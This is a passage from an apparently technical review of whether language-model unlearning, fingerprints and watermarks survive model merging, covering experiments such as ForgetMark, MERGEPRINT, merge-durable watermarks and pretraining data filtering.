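The third weight, which only unlearning changed, is back at 0.03. The first weight is still 0.03 below its original value, although unlearning had raised it by 0.02, because the sibling's change outweighs the unlearning change. A full-strength update can therefore still fail. In the simplified calculation for a single answer, suppose the original model favors the right answer by m0 = 4, unlearning subtracts 5, and the siblings add s. The result is

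m = 4 − 5 + s

If s is 1.5, m rises from −1 to 0.5, and the probability of the right answer rises from 27% to 62%. The builder could raise the unlearning coefficient above 1 to compensate, but that could damage the model's other abilities.

Running the unlearning again on the merged model deals with this interference directly. The builder starts training at θmerged and looks for the weights that minimize

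Lforget(θ) + λ·Lretain(θ)

where the two terms are the losses on the forget and retain sets. Because this training starts from weights that include the siblings' changes, it can compensate for them. However, each merge needs its own training run, and the builder needs the forget set. A developer who has deleted someone's medical records can't hand them out for this purpose. The training can also damage the skills that the siblings contributed, so the retain set has to cover those skills as well as general text.

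*Unmerge* might make this repair possible with less computation, since it edits the weights with a formula instead of training. Its language-model test used only one model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with one set of authors to forget and one random seed. The edit covered feed-forward weights in the last 16 layers. The experimenters also tuned the method lightly using a model trained without the forgotten authors, which a builder would not have, and did not tune the competing methods.

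The builder could instead unlearn the shared base before any fine-tuning, then train every sibling from θu. A linear merge of these siblings keeps all of τu, as shown earlier, and gives θu + Σ wi·σi, where σi is the change from sibling i's own training. The builder has to train each sibling anew, so this approach can't use the thousands of existing public fine-tunes. Adding an existing task vector τi to θu avoids this retraining, but it produces the same model as the first repair, with the same interference.

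Fine-tuning may also undo the unlearning before the merge. In *ForgetMark*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B to unlearn its own answers to 100 questions, then fine-tuned it on ordinary conversations. The share of answers that stayed suppressed fell from 100% to 87% after 1,000 steps, 61% after 5,000 and 23% after 20,000. Including θu among the parents would reduce this effect because it shrinks every σi. Merging a medical model with its original chat model brought back refusals in a similar way.

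### Deep unlearning that lasted through a merge

*ForgetMark* also contains a partial version of the missing experiment, a merge of an unlearned language model with an ordinary sibling. Xu, who also led the work on DNF, and colleagues used unlearning as a fingerprint, since an owner can easily recognize a model that can't give answers its original gives confidently.

They had GPT-4 write questions in ordinary vocabulary and kept the 100 that the original model answered most consistently. They then used LoRA adapters to lower the probability of those answers while training normally on nine times as many general examples, which is a form of gradient difference. They merged the unlearned Mistral-7B-v0.3 with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which had not been through unlearning. An answer counts as suppressed if the model gives it a probability below 1 in 1,000, or if the model's output shares almost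 no words with it.

| Merge weight of the unlearned model | Answers still suppressed, task arithmetic | Answers still suppressed, TIES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 99% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 89% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 11% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 100% |

An even merge preserved all of the forgetting. Under task arithmetic, most of the answers returned as the merge weight fell from 0.3 to 0.2, and nearly all had returned by 0.1, so the sibling evidently did hold them. The CLIP experiment showed the same kind of sudden return.

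The depth of the unlearning probably explains why it lasted so long. Xu and colleagues give figures for Qwen2.5-7B, where the same procedure lowered the average probability of an answer from 0.66 to about 10⁻¹⁷. If the logarithm of the probability falls in proportion to the unlearning coefficient, it passes 1 in 1,000 at a coefficient of

(3 − 0.18) / (16.9 − 0.18) ≈ 0.17

which is a little below the range where the Mistral merge lost its forgetting. Under TIES, the merge weight made no difference at all. This could happen if the program divides each merged change by the merge weights of only those models that still have an entry there. Where the sibling has no entry, the unlearned model's merge weight then cancels out.

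The result is encouraging but may not carry over to typical unlearning. Developers can strongly suppress 100 obscure answers without much harm to the model, but hazardous biology involves thousands of facts closely related to useful ones. Even in this test, average accuracy on 18 benchmarks fell from 0.640 for the original Qwen model to 0.631 after it unlearned 100 answers and 0.593 after 200. Xu and colleagues don't report the general ability of the merged models, so damage to that ability could account for some of the suppression. The test could also miss a fact that the merged model states in different words.

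Such deep unlearning also misses the original goal of matching a model that was never trained on the data. Nothing in that model's training would make it avoid a particular answer so strongly. Strong avoidance is useful in a fingerprint, but after a deletion request it could reveal what the developer removed.

A developer can also try to restrict the update to weights that matter mainly for the forget set. For the reasons given earlier, that could help in a TIES merge but not in a linear one. It can also reduce the model's general performance. Chen and colleagues' pruning method lowered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%, while RMU lowered it only to 78.2%.

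### Training against simulated merges

Two groups that wanted a model's identifying marks to survive merging included a merge step in training. The owner can't know which other fine-tunes people will merge with the model, so both groups used the original model as a stand-in.

Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (2024), in *MERGEPRINT*, did this for a fingerprint made of one secret prompt x and one answer y, such as the word "transformer". With θb as the public base model and θo as the owner's fine-tune of it, they define a pseudo-merged model

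θb + α·(θo − θb)

which keeps only a share α of the owner's task vector. The method then has two steps:

1. Search for a prompt that already pushes the pseudo-merged model toward y, with α = 0.3. The search minimizes the prediction error on y in this model minus a small multiple of the same error in θb, so that the base model and its other descendants don't also produce y.
2. Keep that prompt fixed and train θo until the pseudo-merged model produces y, now with α = 0.1.

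The second step computes the error on a model that contains a tenth of the owner's changes, but applies the correction to the owner's full model. Training therefore continues past the point where the full model gives the answer, until the model with a tenth of the changes gives it too. Searching for a good prompt beforehand takes under two minutes and shortens the training to 18 updates, or about seven minutes.

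Yamabe and colleagues put a fingerprint in WizardMath-7B and merged it with the chat version of Llama-2-7B. The owner could still detect the fingerprint when WizardMath's merge weight was only 0.1, while two older kinds had nearly vanished at 0.5. It also survived equal-weight merges of up to seven models, except when the merge used TIES and the seventh model was Swallow-7B, a Japanese model. Swallow's developers made it by continued pretraining, so its weight changes were probably large enough to determine which sign TIES kept for most weights. The fingerprint changed WizardMath's scores on ten benchmarks by an average of 0.15 points, compared with 0.92 for an ordinary fingerprint.

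The method worked best for a single common word. At a merge weight of 0.5, ten-word sentences came back 66% of the time, and random strings never did. Yamabe and colleagues attribute these lower rates to how unlikely the model was to produce such text in the first place. With 20 fingerprints in one model, most worked perfectly after the merge, but two never appeared and one appeared 17% of the time.

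Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, applied the idea to a text watermark, which has to appear in everything the model writes. In the main version, a secret key selects part of the vocabulary at each position, and the watermark makes those words slightly more likely. Anyone with the key can detect the watermark by counting those words in a text. Developers of open-weight models can't rely on separate software to add the watermark, because users could leave that software out, so they train the model to imitate watermarked output.

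In merge-adversarial training, each step of that imitation works as follows:

1. Take a sample of text and compute the original model's next-word probabilities, with the watermark applied. These are the target.
2. Draw a random merge weight α between 0.1 and 1.
3. Form a temporary merged model, θM = α·θ + (1 − α)·θ0, where θ is the model in training.
4. Measure how far the probabilities from θM are from the target, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical.
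5. Update θ to reduce that distance, leaving θ0 unchanged.

Before any merge, merge training made the watermark no easier to detect than ordinary training did. At a setting that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts, the detector caught 98.0% of English texts from the merge-trained model and 98.7% from the ordinary one. After an even merge with the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, detection for two other watermarking schemes was about 7% and 2% with ordinary training, but 88% and 87% with merge training. Merge training helped less on the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, raising detection from 27.4% to 44.8% at a merge weight of 0.5 and from 9.0% to 13.8% at 0.3.

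The training simulated only linear merges with the original model, but the gains carried over to SLERP, TIES and merges with public fine-tunes. Scharff and colleagues leave DARE combined with TIES for future work. They checked whether merging with the original model is a fair substitute for a longer chain of merges. The merge with the original had the lower detection rate in 93% of settings when the same share of the watermarked model was left, so it was usually the harder test. This was expected, because the models in the chain all descended from the watermarked one and carried some of the watermark. The pattern didn't hold for TIES.

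Most of the loss in quality came from the watermark itself. MMLU accuracy was 68.8% for the original model, 67.5% after ordinary watermark training and 67.6% after merge training. The one clear exception came after further fine-tuning on French, when the merge-trained model scored 54.4% and the ordinary watermarked model scored 60.9%. Merge training took about six hours on eight GPUs, compared with four hours on four for ordinary watermark training, so it used about three times the compute.

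Merge training did little to protect the watermark from fine-tuning. After both models were fine-tuned on German, the detector caught 33.8% of the merge-trained model's English texts and 35.4% of the ordinary model's. But Yamabe and colleagues' fingerprint still worked every time after fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset, while the ordinary fingerprint worked 34% of the time. A developer who uses merge training for unlearning can't assume that it will protect against both merging and fine-tuning.

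### The same objective for unlearning

What follows is a proposal, and these experiments don't test it. The developer would unlearn in such a way that the model forgets at every unlearning coefficient from some minimum cmin up to 1. With

θ(c) = θ0 + c·(θ − θ0)

the objective is to find the θ that minimizes the average, over random values of c between cmin and 1, of

Lforget(θ(c)) + λ·Lretain(θ(c))

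Each step would draw a value of c, build the temporary model θ(c), compute both losses on it and update θ. The final θ would be the unlearned checkpoint. The developer would choose the minimum c based on how much dilution the unlearning should withstand. To cover an even merge of ten models, for example, the minimum would have to be at most 1/10.

Existing forget losses would fit into this, but they might encourage the excessive depth seen in *ForgetMark*. In the simplified calculation, the wrong answer stays ahead down to cmin only if the total effect of unlearning, d, exceeds m0/cmin. If m0 is 4 and cmin is 0.2, d must exceed 20. At full strength, m is then below −16, and the model gives the right answer a probability of less than about one in ten million. NPO's loss hardly changes once an answer is that unlikely, so it would not correct the excessive depth at full strength.

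A fixed target might avoid this, as it does in the watermark training, where every merged version should match the same output probabilities. For unlearning, the target on the forget set would be the output of a model that lacks the knowledge, so both too little and too much forgetting would raise the loss. For TOFU's invented authors, that model could be the one trained without them. Nobody has such a model for knowledge from pretraining, so the developer would need a substitute target, perhaps the output of a much smaller model that knows little about the subject.

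It is an open question whether any weights meet this target over a wide range of c. For small updates, the effect grows roughly in proportion to c, which makes the target harder to meet. With RMU, any leveling of the effect would have to come from the layers after the first edited one.

Unlearning is also harder to preserve through a merge than a fingerprint or a watermark. The fingerprint is a single prompt-response pair whose prompt no ordinary user will type, and some fingerprints already failed when there were 20 of them. The watermark changes word choices slightly without changing the model's knowledge. A forget set can contain thousands of answers, and the retain set would have to include many closely related facts.

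The original model θ0 might also be too weak a stand-in for a sibling, because a sibling trained on the forgotten subject makes the answers more likely than θ0 does. The developer could mix real public siblings into training by building the temporary model as θ0 + c·(θ − θ0) + (1 − c)·τs, with a different sibling's task vector τs at each step. A fair test would then use siblings and merging rules that were not used in training.

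### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

If a developer removes a subject from the pretraining data, θ0 lacks the knowledge and needs no unlearning update. Any merge θ0 + Σ wi·τi also lacks it, unless one of the siblings learned the subject in its own training. Even then, averaging would weaken what that sibling had learned.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this on models with 6.9 billion weights, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens (pieces of words). They used a language model to list terms from the biology texts in the WMDP forget set. They then flagged any document with two or more of those terms and passed it to a small classifier that checked for hazardous material. Fewer than 10% of documents reached the classifier, and the filtering took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier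 and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

O'Brien and colleagues measured no loss of general abilities in the filtered models, which did poorly on the hazardous biology questions. The models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of deliberate fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text. The researchers report that a few hundred steps or fewer are consistently enough to undo existing protections that developers add after pretraining.

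Their experiments measured resistance to fine-tuning, so resistance to merging is an inference from the algebra. One possible loophole is to merge the filtered model with the unfiltered one they published, which has the same architecture. However, the two models come from separate pretraining runs, so averaging them would probably produce noise, as the barrier between Siddiqui and colleagues' separately trained classifiers suggests.

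Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it can't help a developer who receives a deletion request for a finished model. A filtered model can also still use hazardous information that appears in its prompt, for example from a search tool. Unlearning might partly cover this gap. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its hidden representations of harmful text, helps. But circuit breaking changes the weights after pretraining, so a merge would dilute it like any other update, and only the protection from filtering would remain at full strength.

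### Weights altered to block merging

Some developers might prefer that nobody merge the unlearned checkpoint at all. Several methods change a model's weights so that it works normally alone but fails in a merge. The owner can shuffle a layer's hidden units along with their connections. In the attention layers, which determine how much each word draws on the others, the owner can multiply one matrix by a secret matrix and its partner by the inverse, which cancel when the model runs. These changes preserve the model's answers, but its weights no longer line up with those of other fine-tunes of the same base model.

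Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, measured how well this works on image classifiers for eight tasks. After merging with task arithmetic, average accuracy on the protected task was 67.2% without a defense and about 5% with three of the four defenses they tested. But they also show that anyone with the public pretrained model can largely reverse these transformations. They propose a stronger defense that pushes the attention weights away from the pretrained ones during fine-tuning.

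The weakness matters less for unlearning than for protecting a model from theft. A thief wants the model's abilities and has a reason to break the defense, but someone determined to recover removed knowledge can use θ0 if it is public. The defense would only have to stop accidental restoration by people who don't know that merging can cause it. A broken merge would clearly warn them, whereas an ordinary merge that restores the knowledge still looks like a success. But the defense would also break merges for everyone with a legitimate reason to merge the checkpoint, and some of them would probably switch to an older version of the model that still holds the knowledge.
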